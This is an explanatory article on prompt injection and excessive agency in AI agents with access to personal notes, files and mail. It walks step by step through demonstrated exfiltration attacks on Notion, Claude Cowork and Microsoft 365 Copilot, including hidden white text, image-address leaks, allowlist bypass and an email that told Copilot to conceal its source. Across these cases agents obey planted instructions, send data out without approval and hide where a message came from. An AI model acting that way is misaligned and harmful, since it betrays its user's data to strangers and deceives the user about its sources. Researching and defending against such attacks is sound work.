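# AI agents with access to private notes and files: prompt injection, excessive autonomy and overbroad connector permissions

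## How an AI agent reads and changes private notes

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can call tools, such as functions for searching files or sending mail. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now work this way on people's own notes, files, mail, calendars and saved pages. People keep and search this material in applications like Obsidian, Notion or Google Drive, and together it makes up a personal knowledge system. The assistant reaches each service through a connector. Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data sources.

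This access creates risks that a chatbot without tools does not have. A stranger can steer the agent by planting text in a web page or message. The agent can also delete or send the wrong thing on its own. Either failure does more harm when a connector has wider permissions than it needs.

### From the request to the sent mail

Suppose a user types "summarise this week's notes and mail Ana the action points" into an assistant that has one connector to a notes application and another to a mail account.

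The application first assembles a context, meaning all the text the model gets at one step. At the start, this contains system instructions from whoever runs the assistant, a definition of each available tool, and the user's request. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools* shows the software joining the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions into a single system prompt. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary prose and a list of the inputs the tool expects. A notes search might take a phrase and a range of dates, while a mail tool would take a recipient, a subject and a body.

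The model picks a tool by matching these descriptions to the request, without a programmed rule that links the word "notes" to the notes connector. By default, it also determines whether to call any tool. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool. Whoever writes a description therefore has some influence over what the agent does, and a malicious connector's descriptions can contain hidden instructions.

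In this case the model first outputs a structured request with the name of the search tool and this week's dates. The model cannot run the search itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application runs the operation and then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's results. The loop continues as long as the model replies with tool calls.

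On the second pass, the context contains the notes themselves. Suppose there are six: minutes of two meetings, a shopping list, a diary entry, an article the user clipped from the web on Wednesday, and a project page that a colleague also edits. The model still lacks Ana's address, so it requests a mailbox search, which adds several messages to the context, some from people the user has never met. It then writes the action points and emits a call to the mail tool with Ana's address and the finished text.

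At this point the application may have a review gate, where a person or a separate program must approve an action before it takes effect. If so, the user sees the draft and can stop it. If not, the mail goes out, the mail service returns a success message, and the user gets a final reply from the model saying that Ana has the list. The clipped article and the strangers' messages entered the context well before the gate, so a person reviewing the draft sees any effect they had on it but not where that effect came from.

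### Host, client and server

Before MCP, developers wrote a separate adapter for each pairing of an AI application with a service, so ten applications and fifty services would need 500 adapters. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) call this the M × N problem in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of the protocol's security. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs one adapter, or sixty in all.

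The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, divides the work among three components. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. It coordinates the model, keeps the conversation, handles consent and enforces security policy. It also creates and runs clients, each of which manages the connection to a single server. A server is a program that offers a service's functions as tools, so the user in the example has one server for notes and one for mail. Servers can also offer resources (data for the model to read) and reusable prompt templates, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project.

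The client sends a server a "tools/list" request to learn which tools it offers, and the host adds the returned definitions to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client for that server sends a "tools/call" request and passes the result back to the host, which adds it to the conversation.

The servers are isolated from one another, so the mail server cannot read the conversation or look into the notes server. It receives only what a call to it contains. This protects the notes, but only partly, because text from both servers enters the host's context. If the model copies a diary entry into the body of an email, the mail server receives that entry in a valid call. Model Context Protocol documentation leaves context management to applications, so the host developer is responsible for context assembly, the process that decides which texts go into the context and how to mark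 their origin.

Approval is also left largely to the host developer. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a tool call, and that clients "SHOULD" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. The specification uses "MUST", which marks a requirement, when it tells clients to treat annotations (a server's descriptions of how its tools behave) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Human approval is only recommended, yet Gaire and colleagues describe it as the primary and often the only line of defence against an agent's mistakes and misuse.

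### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label a stretch of text as system instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to rank system instructions above the user's request and tool output lowest, and to use tool output as information without following any instructions in it.

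Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of role tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. The result depended almost entirely on the style of the writing rather than the tags. In three of the models, text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output, as a command planted in a clipped article would, registered as user text at 79 to 88%.

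Internal activations predicted behaviour in these tests. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A second experiment gives better evidence of cause. When Ye and colleagues reworded forged passages that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but not the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. These rates are a poor guide to how often current agents fail, because the models in the attack tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, date from 2025, and plain planted commands mostly failed even on those, with success rates of 0 to 2% for every model but one. The experiments do support the explanation that the problem persists because a model can refuse a familiar attack based on its resemblance to attacks from training, without recognising that the words came from a web page.

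The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that he chose the name because both flaws come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. David C expects that prompt injection may never get an equivalent fix, and advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software that constrains what the system can do. Willison also knows of no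 method that prevents prompt injection every time.

### Injection and plain error

Prompt injection is text from someone other than the user or operator that the model follows as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the prompt, as a visitor to a company's public chatbot can. *LLM01*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, also counts a malicious user overriding the operator's instructions as prompt injection. Direct injection is a minor concern for a private notes agent, because normally only the owner types into it and the owner has no reason to attack their own notes.

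An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing a recruiter's screening software to approve it. In the request about Ana, such a line could be in the clipped article, the shared project page or any message in the mailbox search. The person who writes it doesn't need access to the user's accounts.

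An ordinary model error involves no attacker. For example, the agent may write to the wrong Ana when the address book lists two, or treat a worry from the diary as an "action point". The outcome can be as bad as a theft. Error and attack can also combine. Gaire and colleagues describe a planted document that leads a model to wrongly treat itself as authorised to delete a database. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a safeguard, because a filter that detects planted commands will not prevent ordinary errors, while a narrower permission or an approval step can help with both.

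### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an attacker can steal data through an agent. Its three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the private data it specifies, and send that data somewhere its owner did not choose, which is called exfiltration. In the example, the diary is the private data, the clipped article is the untrusted content, and the mail tool is the way to communicate externally. The mail account alone would be enough, since it holds private letters, accepts text from anyone, and can send messages.

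The attack needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them stops it. However, *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) points out that personal assistants cannot avoid private data, because even checking in to a flight may require a date of birth. Untrusted content is already in the notes. The remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave, and Willison reports that vendors who fixed such flaws usually did this. He also warns that these routes are almost limitless. For example, a tool that loads an image from a web address, or shows the user a link to click, can send data to whoever owns the address. MCP encourages users to combine tools from several sources, and vendors cannot block every route for users who do.

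The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can read a stranger's text and delete files can do harm without any way to send data out. The later "Rule of Two" addresses this gap by counting the ability to make changes as well as the ability to send messages.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own authority for them. The stranger who wrote the clipped article cannot open the user's diary, but the agent can, and the stranger's sentence gets the agent to use that access for the stranger. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable". He also reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly,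 the rule would end the example at the second step. Once the agent had read the clipped article, it would have only the rights of the article's author, who has no right to send mail from the user's account, and Ana would get nothing. Much of the difficulty of securing these agents comes from this trade-off, because the user wants one agent both to read everything and to act on it.

### Excessive agency

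The damage a misled agent can do depends on which actions it can take. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's bad output lead to a damaging action, whatever made the output bad, and traces it to three causes.

Excessive functionality means the agent has functions its task does not need. The agent has to read notes to write the weekly summary, but the connector the user installed can also edit and delete them.

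Whether a connector has excessive permissions depends on what the service allows its credentials to do, regardless of which tools the model can see. A connector might only let the model search one notebook, while its access token opens every notebook and permits deletion. This extra access doesn't show in normal use, but anyone who finds a bug in the server could use it.

An agent with excessive autonomy takes high-impact actions that nobody checks first. For example, if a user asks it to tidy up duplicate notes, it might merge them and delete the originals without asking.

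OWASP illustrates the remedies with a personal assistant that summarises mail through a plugin that can also send it. A crafted message leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have chosen a plugin that only reads mail, requested a read-only scope (a scope is a named permission that a service grants to a connector), or made the user press "send" on each draft. Only the third depends on the user reading the draft. The request about Ana rules out the first two as they stand, because the user wants a mail sent. A tool that can write only to Ana would come closer to what the task needs.

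The general principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. OWASP adds that the notes or mail service should enforce this limit, rather than leaving the model to judge whether an action is allowed. MCP allows for this by letting a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit.

When a task requires a risky power, review gates control how the agent uses it. *nanoMuse* (2026), a paper on an open-source personal agent, proposes that users give approvals whose scope they can state in one sentence, such as "once", "for this conversation", or "always for this recipient or folder". Users could look up and revoke each approval, and the approval screen would show the exact action the agent will perform.

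OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth in its 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models, and OWASP (2026) moved it to third. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells security products for agents and backs the list.

### What is different about a personal store

Most security advice assumes an organisation, where separate accounts already divide up the files. According to Anthropic's help page for connectors, Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service. An employee's agent therefore cannot open the payroll folder if the employee cannot. But the sole owner of private notes and files can open all of them, so under the same rule one grant gives the agent access to tax returns, medical letters and years of diaries.

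Private notes and files also contain more material from other people than their owner may realize. A web page clipped into Obsidian is saved as the same kind of text file as a diary entry, and a Google Drive account can contain files that other people shared. After ten years, few people remember which of their notes they wrote and which they pasted. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* cites demonstrations in which a shared Drive file manipulated a connected chatbot and a malicious calendar invitation led to the disclosure of emails. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes how personal agents also save their own memories, settings and records of past tool use and load them into later sessions, which makes it harder to distinguish what the system can trust from what it merely read.

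A private user has no administrator to set limits. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can let Claude search and summarise mail for the whole organisation while blocking it from sending, and members cannot override the setting. A private user can have Claude ask before it uses a given tool, but the same person wants the job finished, answers the prompts and can turn them off. Privacy International expects that people worn down by cookie banners will tick the box that always allows access, though it gives no figures. It also quotes Anthropic and OpenAI advising users to monitor their agents, and objects that this duty fits poorly with a product sold on doing the work for them.

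## Poisoned documents in Notion AI and Claude Cowork

Security firms have shown three times that one planted document can make an AI agent send its user's private data to an attacker. CodeIntegrity published the first demonstration in September 2025, against the new agents in Notion 3.0. PromptArmor published the other two in January 2026, against Notion AI and against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own computer.

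The researchers acted as both attacker and victim, and none of them reported a theft from a real user. That is only weak evidence that no thefts happened, because a theft would leave little trace. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it benefits from alarming findings. However, Notion confirmed and fixed the flaw PromptArmor reported, and Anthropic describes the Cowork leak in its own post.

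| Demonstration | Untrusted input | Private data | Way out | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0 agent, September 2025 | A PDF posing as a customer feedback report | A client list | A web search tool that also accepted web addresses | The model's training against planted instructions |
| Notion AI, January 2026 | A job applicant's résumé | A hiring tracker | The address of an image | An approval prompt that appeared after Notion had saved the edit |
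| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | A Word document posing as a set of instructions for Claude | A loan estimate | An upload to Anthropic's own servers | A list of allowed domains that ignored whose account received the file |

### A client list in a search query

Notion 3.0 introduced agents that draft pages, update databases and run workflows across connected tools, on a schedule if the user wants. Abi Raghuram published the CodeIntegrity attack within about a day of the release.

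The attack began with a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained white text on a white background, worded like an internal work instruction. A person who opened the file would see only the report, but the agent also received the hidden text, because software discards colour when it extracts text from a PDF.

The user uploaded the PDF and asked for a summary. Following the hidden text, the agent opened the team's client list and copied names, companies and annual revenue into one long string. It added this string to the end of a web address that belonged to the attacker, though the hidden text described it as an internal system. The agent then passed the whole address to Notion's web search tool.

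The tool accepted addresses as well as search phrases, so this "search" became a visit to the attacker's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a request for a page includes the full address, which websites commonly log, so the attacker could get the data by reading the server's log.

A web search sends text out, although someone reviewing an agent's permissions would probably class it as harmless reading. The search tool opened web addresses as well as taking search phrases, so the attacker could choose who received the client list. If it had taken only search phrases, the list would have gone to a search company and the attacker would have seen nothing.

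Access rights gave no protection either. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) relays CodeIntegrity's argument that role-based access control, which gives people rights according to their job, cannot stop this attack. The agent was a confused deputy that followed the attacker's instructions using the user's right to open the client list. The remaining defense was the model's own resistance to the planted text, but Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, followed it in the test.

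The malicious instruction can also be in a web page, so the user doesn't have to upload anything. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (October 2025) describes an agent with a search tool and access to a company's internal knowledge base. The agent reads a blog post that contains part of a Wikipedia article and a hidden instruction. It then fetches company data and sends it out through a second search.

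On 22 September 2025, Notion said that it had improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in file attachments, and that users would now have to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it. Administrators could also switch off web access for agents. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, had suggested a blunter short-term fix, which was to stop the search tool from accepting addresses at all. Better detection makes an attack less likely to work, while Willison's change would have closed this route whatever the model did. However, it would also have prevented agents from opening a given page through search. Willison noted that data could still have leaked through Notion's connectors to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Jira.

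In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out that other companies were exposed in the same way. Notion's new approval step had its first public test less than four months later.

### A hiring tracker in an image address

A web page usually stores only the address of an image. When the page opens, the browser requests the image from that address without a click. An agent that can insert an image into a page can therefore make the user's browser contact any server, and the image's address can contain data, just as the search query did.

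PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack that used this behaviour. A user uploaded an applicant's résumé as a PDF and asked Notion AI to help update the notes on that applicant in a hiring tracker. The résumé contained an instruction in one-point white type, covered by a white square, in the blank space between the applicant's title and contact details.

Following the instruction, the agent collected all the text in the tracker and added it to a web address on the attacker's domain. It then inserted an "image" with that address into the tracker page. Notion showed a warning asking whether the user trusted the external site.

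Notion saved the agent's edit before the user answered, and the browser requested the image as soon as the edit took effect, so the data had already reached the attacker even if the user declined. The attacker's log held salary expectations, feedback on candidates, internal details of the role and diversity hiring goals.

The approval prompt failed because the data had already leaked by the time the user could respond. The warning showed an address containing text from the tracker, so a careful user could have recognised the leak but not prevented it. Notion's September control covered links that an agent was about to open, but here the user's browser made the request while displaying an edited page.

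As a second safeguard, Notion AI used a language model to scan uploaded documents and warn about malicious ones. PromptArmor argued that planted text could manipulate the scanning model too, and that an attacker could instead put the instruction in a web page, a Notion page or a connected source, which Notion did not appear to scan. But PromptArmor focused on how data could leave Notion, not on defeating the scan, so its demonstration shows little about how often the scan catches a poisoned résumé. PromptArmor also did not name the model behind Notion AI in the test, so the result cannot be compared with the one for Claude Sonnet 4.

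PromptArmor sent its report to Notion on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts vulnerability reports for other firms. That day, HackerOne acknowledged the report and asked for a different format, which PromptArmor supplied. On 29 December PromptArmor learned that the report had been rejected as "Not Applicable". It published the attack on 7 January 2026. Notion's team then told PromptArmor that HackerOne had rejected the report before it reached them. Notion deployed a fix that night and informed PromptArmor on 8 January.

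Notion fixed the vulnerability two weeks after it was reported, but less than a day after its own staff read the report. The fix was delayed because the first reader did not think the report described a vulnerability.

PromptArmor found a related weakness in Notion Mail's drafting assistant. The assistant displayed external images in drafts, so a user who asked for an email based on one trusted and one untrusted page could leak the trusted page. The exposure was smaller because the assistant seemed to read only the Notion sources the user named. Notion confirmed a fix for document edits, but PromptArmor's timeline lists none for the mail assistant.

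Notion now tells customers on a help page that administrators and agent owners can turn off web search or restrict which addresses agents can reach. It warns that smaller models may be more vulnerable to planted instructions, and compares its protections to email phishing filters, which work in most situations but not all.

### Blocking the image request

To prevent the image leak, PromptArmor advised Notion to stop loading external images from AI edits without explicit approval, and to adopt a strong content security policy. This is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with a page, including a list of domains from which the page may load images. If an agent inserts an image from any other domain, the browser blocks the request. Rewording the planted text can't bypass this rule, because the browser doesn't interpret the text as language.

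The fix predates Notion's agents. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a content security policy, according to his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added its first partial protection to ChatGPT in December 2023. Rehberger counts dozens of similar flaws in AI products since then.

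A content security policy governs only what the browser loads, so it would not have stopped the CodeIntegrity attack, in which the search tool made the request. It can also fail if an allowed domain has an open redirect, which is an address that forwards the browser to any other address it is given. An attacker can use one to route a request through the allowed domain to their own server. PromptArmor warned Notion to check for this in the service that fetches its images.

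A strict list of trusted sites would also annoy users of a notes application, because they paste in pictures from all over the web and a short list would block most of those pictures. OpenAI rejected trusted-site lists as a complete solution for ChatGPT, partly because of redirects and partly because frequent false alarms teach people to click through warnings.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead. It runs a crawler that records public web pages as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. When an agent wants to open a page or load an image automatically, the software looks for the address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it is missing, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning first. An address with the contents of a private hiring tracker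 added to the end would not be in the index. OpenAI applies the same check to searches in its Deep Research product, which covers the route that CodeIntegrity used in Notion.

Rehberger regards this as a significant improvement, but small amounts of data can still leak. An attacker could get 36 ordinary pages into the index, one for each letter and digit, and have the agent visit them in an order that spells out a secret. A nine-digit identity number would take only nine visits, but a document of several pages would take thousands. Rehberger suggests making this harder by stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. A more ordinary risk is that some part of a product lacks the check altogether, as ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps once lacked the earlier version.

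The image route also appeared in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, found that the agent sent messages to the user's own account without approval, and that users had no setting to change this.

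The planted instruction, five lines in an 81-line file, made the agent write the user a Teams message containing external images. The image addresses included download links that would open the user's files for anyone who had them. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images and so sent the links to the attacker, even though no outsider had received the message. The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor ran it first with Microsoft's automatic choice between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then confirmed that it also worked with Opus 4.7 selected. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them. Five trials of one attack cannot establish a general failure rate, but they show that a strong model from 2026 could still follow planted text when the user had loaded it as instructions.

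### A loan estimate in someone else's account

Claude Cowork had a stronger barrier than either Notion product. The agent works on a folder that the user selects, and any code it writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access that folder but not the user's other files. Anthropic chose this design because it could not expect office workers to judge technical commands in an approval prompt.

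Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic also restricted Cowork's outbound web traffic by default to a specific list of domains, called a network allowlist, partly to prevent this kind of theft. A content security policy does roughly the same for a web page.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. In the demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a Word document of the sort people share on online forums. The document was disguised as a "skill", a file of instructions for Claude on how to do a particular kind of task. The planted text was again in one-point white type, this time with the lines squeezed together.

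The user asked Cowork to analyse the files using the skill. Cowork read the hidden instruction and, without asking for approval at any point, ran a command that uploaded the largest available file to Anthropic's Files API, a service that lets programs store files for use with Claude. The instruction included an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account, so the file was uploaded to that account. The attacker could then question Claude about the file, a loan estimate that contained financial figures and partial social security numbers.

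PromptArmor ran this version against Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm describes as more resistant, also sent customer records to an attacker's account. The larger model was therefore still vulnerable, but the tests do not show how much safer it was than Haiku, because the scenarios differed and PromptArmor gave no success rates.

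It is harder for a model to be suspicious of a skill than of a résumé, because the user has asked it to follow the skill. PromptArmor says that an ordinary document would also have worked. Anthropic found a more direct version of this problem in February 2026, in an internal test of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that when the instruction comes from the user, there is nothing unusual for a filter to catch, so the protection has to come from limits on files and network traffic. Cowork had both kinds of limit, but they did not prevent the theft of the loan estimate.

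### Why the allowed domain was not enough

Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so Anthropic's API domain had to be on the allowlist. But every developer who uses the API contacts the same domain. The server identifies the customer by the access key in the request and saves any upload to that key's account.

The program that enforced the allowlist let the request through because Anthropic's domain was on the list. It did not check the key. Anthropic said that the data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox "worked perfectly."

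Domain allowlists have the same problem with other services that host many customers under one domain. An allowlist that permits a file-sharing service permits uploads to a stranger's account on it, unless something also checks the account.

Allowlists can work when strangers cannot receive data at the permitted destinations. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of agents that read hostile web pages while holding a secret, reports that an allowlist reduced leaks to zero by construction "when destinations are closed". Anthropic's API was not closed, since an attacker could open an account.

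Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits every function a program can reach there. In Cowork, permission to call the model had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix adds a program inside the virtual machine, called a proxy, that intercepts outgoing traffic. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that carry an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other API customers' requests.

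### The slow response to a known route

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger used the same upload service in October 2025, before PromptArmor did, to steal data from Claude's ordinary chat product. The chat product could run code. Its default network setting was called "Package managers only", which suggests that it allowed only software downloads, but Anthropic's API was first on its list of permitted domains.

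In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a malicious document. The planted text made Claude retrieve the user's last conversation, save it to a file and upload it to the attacker's account. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused repeatedly, apparently because a visible access key looked suspicious, until Rehberger reworked the text. The network check never blocked the upload.

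Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on 25 October 2025. The ticket was closed within an hour as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope. On 30 October, Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope and that the closure had been a process error. Rehberger had proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, the principle behind Anthropic's later proxy. Cowork nevertheless launched about eleven weeks after the report with the flaw still unfixed.

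Anthropic first responded to the Cowork finding with advice to users. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) summarises the support page advice, which was to be careful about granting access to sensitive files, limit browsing to trusted sites and monitor Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also promoting Cowork for organising one's desktop, and quoted Willison's view that it was unfair to ask this of non-programmers.

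The objection is strong, and Anthropic's own reasoning supports it. The company built Cowork around a virtual machine because it did not expect ordinary users to assess what the agent was doing. A user in the demonstration would also have seen little beforehand, since the instruction was invisible on the page and the upload needed no click. Keeping financial documents away from the agent, as Anthropic advised, would have prevented the loss, but it rules out much of the work people want such an agent to do. Anthropic's Cowork guidance still included that advice in mid-2026.

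*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that by 16 January Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine and change how it interacted with the vulnerable API. The engineering post of May 2026 describes the finished repair but not when users received it.

In March 2026, after Anthropic had repaired Cowork, Oasis Security, which sells access management for agents, reported that the upload route still worked from the ordinary Claude website. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes a link that opened a new chat with a prompt already typed in. Part of the prompt was invisible in the text box. When the user pressed Enter, the hidden part told Claude to search past conversations for sensitive material and upload what it found to the attacker's account. An open redirect on Anthropic's site let an attacker place the link behind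 a search advertisement that showed a genuine Claude address. The attack worked even if the user had no connectors or shared folders, because it took private data from the conversation history. Anthropic fixed the invisible text, but Oasis described the remaining issues as still "being addressed" when it updated its page on 27 May.

Web search was another possible way for data to leave Cowork. Pluto Security, a security firm that examined Cowork after the proxy was in place, praised its layered network controls but noted that web search bypasses them entirely, as Anthropic's documentation acknowledges. Pluto did not demonstrate data theft this way. Since 29 May 2026, administrators have been able to control which hosts Cowork may fetch when it processes search results, according to a change log kept by PromptArmor. Pluto found that the Pro and Max plans, which individuals buy, offered essentially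 none of the organisational controls.

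## Unsafe context assembly: EchoLeak and planted memories

In the Notion and Cowork demonstrations, the user gave the agent a poisoned file. An assistant that searches its user's mail and notes can also find poisoned text on its own, because the software that fills its context selects text by relevance, regardless of who wrote it. In 2025, researchers used this to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email that the victim never had to open. The problem is worse if an assistant saves what it has read, because a planted sentence can then reappear in later sessions as if the user had said it.

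### How retrieval chooses what the model reads

Ten years of mail and notes will not fit into a model's context, so the application selects a few passages for each question. Engineers call this step retrieval and the whole process retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

In a common design, software first cuts every document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the model that writes the answer, turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers). Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When the user asks a question, the software computes a vector for the question too and compares it with each stored vector, usually by cosine similarity:

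sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The software pastes the highest-scoring chunks, say the top ten, into the context next to the question.

Suppose a user asks when the boiler is due for a service. The user's note about the last service might score 0.81, a message from the plumber 0.78, and an unsolicited email headed "Your boiler service" 0.84. All three enter the context, with the stranger's email first, because the scoring formula does not include who wrote each document. The software may check that the user is allowed to read each document, but the stranger's email passes that check because it is in the user's inbox.

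The stranger also has an advantage over the other two writers, because only the stranger is writing in order to be found.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot found by itself

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can email them. Aim Security, now part of Cato, found that an outsider's email was enough to steal data and named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft confirmed and fixed it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the firm's own account, and it ends by recommending the protection Aim sold against this kind of attack.

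The attack began with a long email from an outside address. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, but it missed these because they read as if they were meant for the human recipient and the email never mentioned Copilot, assistants or AI.

The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover. A short email on one subject would have matched few questions, so Aim divided the text into sections, each introduced as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as starting a new job or taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each. If the retrieval software split the email into chunks, each section could match different questions. Aim did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked and guessed that it resembled the design described above. In its tests, Copilot retrieved the email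 for questions on various topics.

When an employee's question led Copilot to retrieve the email, the email entered the same context as any private material Copilot had found for that question. The attacker's planted text requested the most sensitive information in that context, so the attacker did not need to know any file names. According to Ravia, the data that could leak included the chat history, any document Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

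EchoLeak sent the data out in the address of an image, as the later attack on Notion AI did. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter missed a form of Markdown that puts the address on a separate line. Microsoft's content security policy would still have blocked the browser from loading an image from the attacker's domain. However, the policy allowed Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the request to that service, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the secret still in the address.

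Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have revealed the email. The planted text included an instruction to the "recipient" not to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, but that is ordinary use of the product. Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

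Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Aim's discovery and report to January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a shared public catalogue of flaws. In the GCVE (2025) record, Microsoft rates its severity 9.3 out of ten (critical), and the US standards institute NIST rates it 7.5 (high). Both judged the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality serious. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

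EchoLeak got through four safeguards: the classifier, the link filter, the content security policy and the source references. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points, and that a lasting fix would need a fundamental redesign. Aim has a commercial interest in this view because it sells interim protection, but the structure of the attack supports it. Three of the safeguards acted on the output, after a stranger's text and the user's files had entered the same context. The classifier acted earlier, but it had to recognise a malicious message that looked like office mail.

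Ravia therefore places the main fault at the point where the outside email influenced the handling of internal data, which Aim calls an "LLM scope violation". This is another confused deputy problem, because the sender used Copilot's access to reach files the sender had no right to read. Reddy and Gujral similarly conclude that a system blocks EchoLeak by design if it never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

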